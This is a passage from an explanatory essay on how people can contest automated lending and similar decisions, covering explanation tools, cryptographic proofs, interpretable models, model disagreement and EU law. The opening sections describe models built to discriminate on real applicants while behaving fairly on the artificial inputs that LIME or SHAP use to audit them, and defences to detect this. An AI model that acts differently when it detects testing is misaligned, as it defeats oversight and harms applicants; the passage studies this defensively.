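Slack and colleagues showed that a model can make unfair decisions about real applicants but fair ones about the artificial applicants that LIME or SHAP uses to test it. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a way to detect this. A model normally gives similar people similar decisions, so it is suspicious if an artificial applicant gets a different decision from the most similar real applicants.

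Their program finds the nearest real cases and separates those with the same decision from those with the opposite one. It then calculates

distance to opposite decisions / (distance to same decisions + distance to opposite decisions)

If the cases with the same decision are at a distance of 1 and the others at 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are reversed, it is 0.25, which is more suspicious. The program compares these scores for real and artificial applicants, and a large gap suggests that the model treats the two groups differently.

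Carmichael and Scheirer tested honest and disguised models on the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues. The gaps were as follows:

| Explanation tool | Honest models | Disguised models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A suitable threshold separates all the disguised models from the honest ones. The margin is comfortable for SHAP, but for LIME the threshold has to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The researchers found this range using models they already knew to be honest or disguised. A reviewer who had to choose the threshold in advance could easily accuse an honest bank or clear a dishonest one.

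The program can also discard the suspicious artificial applicants and run the explanation tool again. On the COMPAS data, this made race reappear as an important factor. But the method needs realistic files for comparison, which may be hard to get, and Carmichael and Scheirer tested it only against the attack by Slack and colleagues. They did not test it against a company that used the disguise only some of the time.

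Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, tried a simpler defence, which multiplies each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. LIME fails abruptly once the disguised model becomes quite good at recognising artificial applicants, while SHAP starts to fail earlier but more gradually. On the COMPAS data, the combination worked against the disguise for longer than either tool alone. This is weak evidence, because the researchers used disguises designed for LIME or SHAP. They acknowledge that a fair test would need one designed for SHLIME.

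SHLIME could give poor reasons even if it resisted every attack. When the bank compares Ana with all applicants, LIME gives her debt a coefficient of −3 and SHAP gives it a share of −6. Their product is +18, which suggests that her debt helped her. Chauhan and colleagues did not test how well SHLIME explains ordinary decisions.

A reviewer can avoid much of this problem by testing the model with real people's files, or with copies that change one detail in a plausible way. If the model was built to disguise its behavior when it detects artificial applicants, these files are less likely to trigger the disguise.

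### Cryptographic proofs

A bank may refuse to show a reviewer its model because the model is valuable or confidential. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets an applicant verify how the bank computed her explanation without seeing the model. It uses two cryptographic tools. A commitment is a short code that ties the bank to one model without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof lets the bank prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used.

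*ExpProof* applies these tools to LIME:

1. The bank commits to its model before it receives any applications, and either publishes the LIME settings or commits to them too.
2. The applicant supplies a random number, which the bank combines with a secret number to which it is already committed. This determines the artificial applicants, so the bank cannot keep generating new sets until it likes the result.
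3. The bank computes the decision and the explanation, along with a proof that it used the committed model and fitted LIME's formula correctly.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

For standard versions of LIME and small neural networks, creating a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The networks had two layers of 16 units each and up to 23 inputs, and the researchers used a server with 64 processors. Creating a proof took nearly five minutes for a version that first searches for the point where the decision changes and explains the model there. Proofs could take much longer for a lender with a much larger model.

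With such a proof required, the bank could not explain one model while deciding with another, rerun LIME until it got a convenient result, or change the settings for a particular applicant. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could commit to a model trained to discriminate while producing innocent-looking explanations. It could also choose convenient settings at the start and apply them to every applicant.

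The proof also doesn't show that LIME identified the reason that drove the decision. If a bank used a neighbourhood so narrow that LIME missed a debt threshold, the proof would confirm that the bank had correctly computed a misleading explanation. It would also confirm a calculation based on the wrong debt in Ana's file, because the cryptography can't check what she really owes.

### With the code, data and logs

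A reviewer with full access can recompute the decision from the stored file and the version of the model the bank was using at the time. Ana's score should come out as 30. Any other result would mean that the records are incomplete, the bank used a different model, or somebody changed the decision. A matching score confirms the calculation but not the figures that went into it, so the reviewer still has to compare the income with Ana's payslips and the debt with the lender's statement.

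She can then recompute the explanation. This can reveal the errors and convenient choices described earlier, but only if the bank saves the file, the model version, the explanation settings and any random numbers when it makes the decision. For a language model, the bank also needs to save the instructions and the reasoning.

As Bordt and colleagues argue, even a reviewer with full access cannot establish that one explanation is the correct one. But the reviewer can show that a particular statement about the model is false, or that the bank did not follow its own procedure.

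Public school teachers in Houston, Texas, could lose their jobs over low scores that nobody outside the company that produced them could recompute. The school district rated teachers using a program from the software company SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on her students' test results. SAS kept its formulas and code secret even from the district, which did not check the scores itself. In the teachers' dispute with the district, their expert saw more of the code than an individual teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores.

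In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The court observed that a typing mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The district had also told teachers that it could not correct one score without paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

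The court said that if a public body bases important employment decisions on a secret program that is incompatible with fair procedure, the proper remedy is to end the policy. It did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, and it rejected the teachers' separate argument that the ratings were too irrational to use at all. The district settled later that year, before trial, and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

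The teachers therefore won a significant concession without proving that any particular score was wrong. They relied on a constitutional right to fair procedure that applies to public bodies, so Ana could not use it against a private bank. She would need another rule requiring the bank to let somebody check its decision.

### Models simple enough to read

If a model is simple enough for people to follow, the bank can give the applicant the rule itself instead of an approximation. Cynthia Rudin (2019), a computer scientist, argues for using such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She points out that an explanation that perfectly matched a complicated model could replace it. An imperfect explanation would be wrong about some cases, and an applicant who relied on it could not tell whether hers was one of them.

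Rudin argues that simple models are often nearly as accurate as complex ones on tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's income or criminal record, contrary to the usual objection that they make more mistakes. Her examples include the three-rule alternative to COMPAS mentioned earlier and a readable model for home-equity loans, which Chen, Lin, Rudin and colleagues (2018) built and reported to be as accurate as neural networks. These examples come from researchers who favour such models, but other results on similar data also suggest that the difference is small. On German Credit, the logistic regression trained by Bordt and colleagues was right 76% of the time, and the neural networks of Le Merrer and Trédan averaged 77%, though the two teams did not use identical tests.

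The decision trees in *XAudit* offer a more direct comparison, because Yadav and colleagues trained small and large ones on the same data:

| Task | Nodes in smallest tree | Accuracy | Nodes in largest tree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 188 | 85.1% | 1,158 | 84.6% |
| Predicting credit-card default | 234 | 81.1% | 1,030 | 81.7% |
| Predicting the type of forest on a piece of land | 119 | 77.9% | 4,196 | 87.4% |

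The extra size added almost no accuracy on the two tasks about people, but nearly ten percentage points on the forest data. A tree with 188 nodes is too large to understand at a glance, although no applicant would have to answer more than nine of its questions. How much accuracy a simpler model loses depends on the task, so a bank that claims to need a complicated model should have to show how much accuracy it would lose without it. Even a small loss can matter to a large lender and to the additional people it would wrongly refuse.

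Using a readable model does not guarantee an honest letter. The bank refused Ana using a formula about as simple as a lending model can be, yet told her only that her income was too low. Bordt and colleagues expected simple models to be harder to manipulate than explanations of complicated ones, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing this when the two sides' interests conflict.

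## Grounds of appeal that do not depend on the explanation

Ana could win her appeal without learning why the bank refused her. If she proves that the bank should have lent to her by its own standards, it does not matter whether her letter gave the real reason. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations do not prove this, and they propose three other kinds of evidence: disagreement among equally good models, errors in the applicant's file, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

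### What counts as a wrong decision

The framework starts from the decision-maker's own aim. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. The bank can't know in advance who will repay, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and lends if the estimate is above a threshold, τ. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions:

| Decision | What it depends on | Rule |
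|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether this applicant would in fact repay | Approve if y = 1 |
| Epistemically correct | How often people with her true details repay | Approve if p(x) > τ |
| Actual | The model's estimate from the details on file | Approve if p̂(x̃) > τ |

Here y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not, x stands for her true details, and x̃ for the details on file. The true chance of repayment is p, and the model's estimate is p̂. For Ana, x is an income of 33 and a debt of 6, while x̃ is an income of 30 and a debt of 10.

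A decision can be correct given the available evidence and still turn out badly. Suppose a bank lends only when more than 80% of people with an applicant's details repay, accepting that some borrowers will default. If the figure for one applicant is 85%, the bank is right to lend to her, even if she then loses her job and defaults.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Correctness here is judged by the bank's own standards, so an applicant who thinks the threshold is too strict needs a different argument. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this approach because most disputes are settled by negotiation and never reach a court, and a bank that is sincere about its aims should give way to proof that it has missed them.

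### Why an explanation reveals only a nearby error

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find grounds for appeal by comparing an explanation with their own expectations. If an applicant is told that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, she will suspect a fault in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that even if the explanation is accurate and her expectation is sound, the fault may affect someone else's case rather than hers.

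Suppose a counterfactual describes someone almost identical to her who would have got the loan. If two such similar people deserve the same decision, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the imaginary approval. Freiesleben and colleagues construct an example with a single input x between 0 and 1, a true chance of repayment equal to x, and a threshold of 0.5. The model's estimate is

p̂(x) = 2x if x is below 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

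An applicant at 0.2 has an estimated 0.4 chance of repaying, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the bank refuses her. At 0.26 the estimate would be 0.52, and the bank would accept her. (The paper uses 0.25, where the estimate only equals the threshold.) She has found a real error, since an applicant at 0.26 has only a 26% chance of repaying. But the bank was right to refuse her, and if it corrected the error, it would refuse the applicant at 0.26 too.

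A surprising LIME coefficient is even weaker evidence. In the same example, the bank estimates an 80% chance for an applicant at 0.6 and lends to her. LIME reports that the estimate falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. The estimates near her are therefore wrong, but every decision within 0.1 of her is right, because the true and estimated chances are both above 0.5. Even the conclusion that the estimates are wrong requires LIME's line to fit the model closely enough:

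average of (LIME's line − model's estimate)² < variance of (LIME's coefficient × input)

The right-hand side is the smallest possible average squared gap between a decreasing line and a curve that never decreases. If LIME's error is smaller than that, the model's estimate must decrease somewhere in the neighbourhood.

Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018, looks for a rule that almost guarantees the decision for similar people. Freiesleben and colleagues applied the idea to a small decision tree trained on the German Credit data. The tree refused everyone with a certain checking-account status who wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months, a rule that covered 83 people in the training data. The researchers then supposed that anyone with a loan longer than 31 months and enough savings should be accepted. Ten people met both rules, so if the savings rule is sound,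 the tree was wrong about those ten. When an anchor has exceptions, the conflict proves an error only if

share of similar cases that meet both rules > 1 − precision of the anchor

where the precision is the share of cases meeting the anchor that get the predicted decision. Otherwise the exceptions could account for all of the overlap.

An applicant without the savings learns from this only that the tree misjudged other people. But an applicant who has the savings can show, without the anchor, that her own refusal is wrong by a standard assumed to be sound. The claim that these conflicts reveal errors only "somewhere" nearby is therefore too pessimistic for rules that directly cover the applicant, such as a bank's published limit on debt.

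The researchers also trained a much deeper tree on the same data and searched for the refused applicant who needed the smallest change to be accepted. That applicant had asked for 1,344 and, contrary to common sense, would have been accepted if they had asked for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight. This exposes a fault in the tree, but does not establish that the applicant would have repaid.

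The deep tree was a deliberately poor model. It was right for 68% of people in the test data, while approving everyone would have been right for 70%. It also refused 26.4% of the good borrowers. In a test set of 200 people, these rates imply that about 37 of its 70 refusals were mistakes. A refused applicant who knew this record would have had a better argument than one based on the odd counterfactual.

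Such oddities can still help to start an appeal. If a bank refused someone a loan but would have approved a larger one, it should at least review the decision. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Evidence that triggers a review is enough to meet that definition, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask for enough evidence to overturn the decision.

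### When equally good models disagree

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models can produce different decisions for the same person. Developers make many choices when they train a model. Some reflect knowledge of the subject, some follow convention, and some are arbitrary, such as the number used to start a random process. If other choices would have produced an equally good model that approved the applicant, the bank needs a reason for using the one that refused her.

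Suppose the bank repeats its training process 100 times with different choices, and all 100 models are equally sound. For one applicant, 38 models approve and 62 refuse. If the epistemically correct decision is to refuse her, the 38 are wrong. If it is to approve her, the 62 are wrong. So whichever decision is correct, at least 38% of the models are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove the general result:

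chance that a randomly drawn model errs ≥ the smaller of (chance of approval, chance of refusal)

The estimated bound in this case is 0.38. It applies to a model drawn at random from those the process could have produced, provided the applicant's inputs are correct.

The bound does not mean that this refusal has a 38% chance of being wrong. The refusal is wrong only if the bank should have approved her, and counting the models does not show whether it should have. If refusing her was correct, the bank drew one of the 62 models that got her case right, and the bound would still be 0.38. A bound of zero would not mean that the decision was right either, because all the models could have learned the same mistake from the same records.

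The estimate also depends on the number of models. With 100 models, chance alone could move it from 0.38 to anywhere between about 0.28 and 0.48. Small sets understate disagreement on average. If the true split is even and the bank trains only two models, they will agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving 0.5. The average estimate is then 0.25, half the true figure.

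Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested how to build a good set of models. They call the same estimate the "conflict ratio". In their artificial data, the outcome was a coin toss for half of the cases, so the models should have split evenly on those. The researchers trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 cases, varying only the settings, and the trees agreed far too often. Only 200 trees were needed to come close to the right answer when each learned from its own random sample of the data. On American survey data about employment, training the models on identical data again revealed the fewest people whose cases were in dispute.

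This matters for the proposal by Freiesleben and colleagues because their definition keeps the data fixed and varies the other choices. A bank that followed it literally could report little disagreement even if a slightly different sample of past customers would have changed the decision. Their proof would still work with resampled data, as long as the bank's own model can count as a random draw from the resulting set of models. Kristof Meding is an author of both papers, so the two papers do not independently support using the measure.

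A bank could object that Frohnapfel and colleagues set too low a standard for a good model, since they included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one. On the employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, so one that was right 68% of the time could also vote. The bank could argue for excluding the weaker models, which would probably reduce the disagreement.

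The bank also has to decide how to handle a split. A majority vote would confirm the refusal, 62 to 38. If the bank approved everyone with at least 38 models in favour, it would lend to many people whom most of its models rejected, which amounts to lowering its threshold. It seems more reasonable to have a person examine the case when the models split. If most of the estimates are close to the threshold, a little more information about the applicant might settle whether she qualifies. If the estimates are far apart, the models' training data probably included too few people like her, and the bank has less reason to rely on any of them.

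### Correcting the file

An error in the file gives Ana a stronger case, because it concerns her own decision and she can prove it with documents. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that applicants receive the information the decision-maker used about them and have "what-if" access to the model, meaning that they can submit a limited number of altered files and see the results. The refusal is epistemically contestable if

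decision for her true details ≠ decision for the details on file

assuming that the model makes the correct decision when it has the correct details. This is a strong assumption, but the bank is in no position to deny it. If it replied that its model could not be trusted with her true figures, it would be undermining its own reason for refusing her.

Ana would first ask for her file and find both errors. She could then submit three queries, one with both corrections, one with only the income corrected, and one with only the debt corrected. From the results, she would know that she needs a statement from her lender and that her payslips will not be enough. She would learn this before using her only appeal, and without having to settle whether income or debt was the main reason for the refusal.

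What-if access also helps when an input can only be estimated. A self-employed applicant whose monthly income varies could try several reasonable estimates. If the model accepts her with most of them, she can argue that the bank refused her because of how it happened to estimate her income.

Some errors occur after the data enter the system. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank denies her a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The figure might be out of date, or the bank might have used the wrong formula to calculate it. If the formula is wrong, she could resubmit her correct income and debt and get the same refusal. She would need to see the ratio, so access to the file should include the figures the system calculates as well as those it collects.

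A counterfactual would help Aisha only if it happened to include the ratio and the figure she needed, since she could then see that her real ratio already met the requirement. Huang and Grote point out that data errors can occur anywhere, so no method of choosing counterfactuals will reliably reveal them. They recommend that the bank ask applicants to confirm their records and rerun the model if anything changes.

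### Facts the model never saw

A file can be accurate and still omit something important. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student whom a professor accuses of cheating. The student presents early drafts, handwritten notes and the document's version history, and a fair professor takes them into account. An automated system uses only the inputs its designers chose, so someone has to add such facts from outside.

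Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if including it changes the epistemically correct decision. Suppose a bank requires more than an 80% chance of repayment, and 70% of people with an applicant's income and debt repay. She has a signed contract for a better job starting next month, and 90% of people with her details and such a contract repay. Writing e for the contract,

p(x) = 0.7 < 0.8, but p(x, e) = 0.9 > 0.8

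The model made no mistake with the information it had. The refusal is wrong because the bank now knows more.

The argument for reversing it rests on what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues add a theorem that ideal models do not make more wrong decisions on average when they use an additional fact. The theorem as stated is guaranteed only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a bank's threshold is 0.8 and the model estimates an 81% chance of repayment for everyone. The bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 19%. A new fact then splits them into two equal groups with chances of 84% and 78%. The bank now lends only to the first group and is wrong about 47% of people, mostly because it refuses people who would have repaid.

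The argument still holds if some errors cost more than others. A threshold of 0.8 makes sense for a bank that considers a default four times as costly as turning away a good customer. With errors weighted this way, using the new fact lowers the average cost per applicant from 0.76 to 0.71. More information still helps the bank achieve its aims, even though the bank makes more mistakes.

The bank has no model that includes the contract, so the applicant has to explain why it makes her more likely to repay, and the bank has to judge how much more likely. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. They think the bank should be most willing to listen when its model is not very accurate or is uncertain about the applicant, so if retrained versions of the model disagree about her, that could support her request to consider new facts.

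Contesting a decision can take a lot of expertise, as a case from Huang and Grote shows. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the model would not have predicted this if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and tiredness. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so this pattern does not apply to him. The explanation is useful here because he can see from it what to rebut.

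However, rebutting the pattern may not overturn the prediction. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so his diagnosis removes one reason for the prediction but may add another. A loan applicant faces the same problem when a new fact rebuts the bank's stated reason but does not raise her overall chance of repayment above the threshold.

### Letting people choose their own questions

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals could do more for appeals if applicants chose them, and propose letting each applicant test a limited number. Kyle Behm could have asked whether a better personality test result would have got him an interview, and then whether more experience would have. The employer could not have steered him towards a harmless reason, because he would have chosen the questions.

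Discrimination shows why one question may not be enough. Race and sex might matter only in combination, so Huang and Grote note that the number of counterfactuals needed grows exponentially with the number of forbidden factors. With k yes-or-no factors there are

2ᵏ − 1

combinations to change. Three factors give seven, and ten give 1,023. Somebody with five queries has to decide whether to test her most plausible suspicions first or to spread her queries over different kinds of factor, such as her finances, her behaviour and her background.

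Choosing a query takes knowledge that the person appealing may lack. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but might not have realised that it affected his test result or that the result counted against him. Even after confirming this, he would need to use records of his past work to argue that the disorder did not make him worse at the job. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers to help people choose queries and interpret the answers, much as a doctor asks questions that a patient with a headache would not think of. They also suggest publishing summaries of which features usually matter most to the model.

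Welfare advisers already do similar work. *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface designed to help social counsellors understand and challenge a system for detecting welfare fraud. A counsellor who handles many such cases could also notice a fault that no single client would recognise.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

These proposals vary widely in cost. Showing applicants their files is cheap. Training 200 models should be fairly cheap for a bank using decision trees, which could do it once and then run every applicant through all of them. Retraining a large language model 200 times would cost much more. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that each additional model would also have to meet standards of fairness and accountability. Considering new facts probably costs the most, because a person has to read and assess them in each case,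 and case workers would add to this expense.

What-if queries can also expose the model. Freiesleben and colleagues would let applicants see the model's estimate, which reveals more than a yes or no. Ana's three queries returned scores of 48, 36 and 42, from which she can work out that each thousand of income adds two points and each thousand of debt subtracts three. That is the bank's entire formula. Reconstructing a complicated model would take many more queries, but applicants could share their results.

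The bank could answer only yes or no and limit the number of queries. Huang and Grote accept a limit partly for privacy, since a model's answers can sometimes reveal sensitive information, but they acknowledge that a limit makes people less likely to find the evidence they need. A reasonable compromise would be to allow unlimited corrections to entries the applicant can document and limit the more speculative questions.

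Gaming is a smaller problem for appeals than for new applications. Once Ana learns that an income of 35 would have been enough, she might falsely claim it next time. But to overturn the past decision, she has to prove what her income was when she applied, so knowing the threshold doesn't help her unless she can forge payslips. Huang and Grote are more concerned that people who are already well off can adapt more easily to what they learn about a model, which could widen existing inequalities.

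New facts are easier to game, because applicants can choose which ones to submit. The theorem about additional evidence compares models that receive the new fact for every applicant, whether it helps or hurts. On appeal, an applicant will mention her new job but not that she has promised to cover her sister's unpaid loan. The bank can reduce this problem by asking about related facts, although this makes each review longer.

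### When the bank supplies the evidence

Ana has to trust the bank to answer her queries using the same model that refused her. If the bank used a different model, she would find that as hard to detect as the invented explanations that Le Merrer and Trédan described, because she knows the outcome of only her own file.

Disagreement among models is especially easy to hide. A bank that wanted to report low disagreement could train every model on the same data and vary only settings that hardly matter. This procedure would look reasonable, as would choosing a convenient distance measure for counterfactuals. Freiesleben and colleagues require the models to be a random sample of plausible, high-performing ones, chosen without regard to the applicant, and someone other than the bank would have to check that they are.

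They acknowledge that their framework suits cases where both sides want the right decision, and they leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate when interests conflict. In that situation, errors in the file are the most reliable ground for appeal, because the statement proving Ana's debt comes from another lender and a reviewer can watch the bank rerun the model with the corrected figure. If Ana appeals with new facts instead, the bank can't tamper with the evidence but can still dismiss it as unimportant.

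### Wrongs these grounds miss

All three kinds of evidence can fail to expose discrimination. Suppose women in a bank's records have repaid slightly less often, perhaps because past discrimination left them with worse jobs. A model that deducts points from women could then be epistemically correct, because sex helps predict repayment in those records. A woman it rejects might have an accurate file and no new facts to offer, and 100 retrained models might all reject her. Her conflict ratio would be zero, but she would still have a legal complaint.

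Freiesleben and colleagues set aside such ethical objections, which other researchers have studied at length, but accept that a person may contest a decision on either kind of ground. What-if queries could still help this woman if the bank let her change the entry for sex. If that change alone reversed the refusal, she would have the same ground for contesting it as Kenji, regardless of how the model treats women on average.

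The queries are less useful when the model relies on something related to sex, such as part-time work. To show that women in general do worse under the model, she would need figures for many applicants, which only the bank or a regulator is likely to have.

### How much of this the law already provides

Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all of this evidence. Their argument is strongest for errors in the file, because the rights of access and correction discussed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already let Ana get the debt figure and have it corrected.

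Article 22(3) also provides a basis for the right to present new facts, because it lets a person express her point of view on an automated decision. Freiesleben and colleagues read this as a right to submit information that the model did not consider. That reading seems natural, since expressing her view would be of little use if she could only repeat what was already in the file. But the article does not specify how much weight the company must give her submission, so a bank could read her employment contract and still refuse her.

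The closest support for what-if queries is the Court's suggestion that a company could give a counterfactual explanation, though the Court's press release describes this only as something that "could" be appropriate. Freiesleben and colleagues go much further by letting the applicant choose the changes and run the model herself. They argue that a right to explanation should cover any evidence that helps her understand the decision, but the Court has not held this.

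Disagreement among models is the ground of appeal with the weakest support in the GDPR. Freiesleben and colleagues rely on Recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and measures to minimise the risk of errors, but a recital does not create a duty by itself. Since the right to an explanation covers the procedure "actually applied", a bank could also reply that it never applied the other 99 models to anyone. In many cases, those models won't exist until somebody demands them.

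Frohnapfel and colleagues find a different basis in the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. They argue that providers could use conflict ratios to do this, and recommend that providers give the organisations using their systems a tool to calculate each person's ratio. They concede that this goes beyond those organisations' current obligations, and that the Act does not explain which persons to assess. The documentation would go to authorities and to the organisations using the system, so an applicant would have no direct right to see her own ratio. The Digital Omnibus has postponed these requirements, among others.
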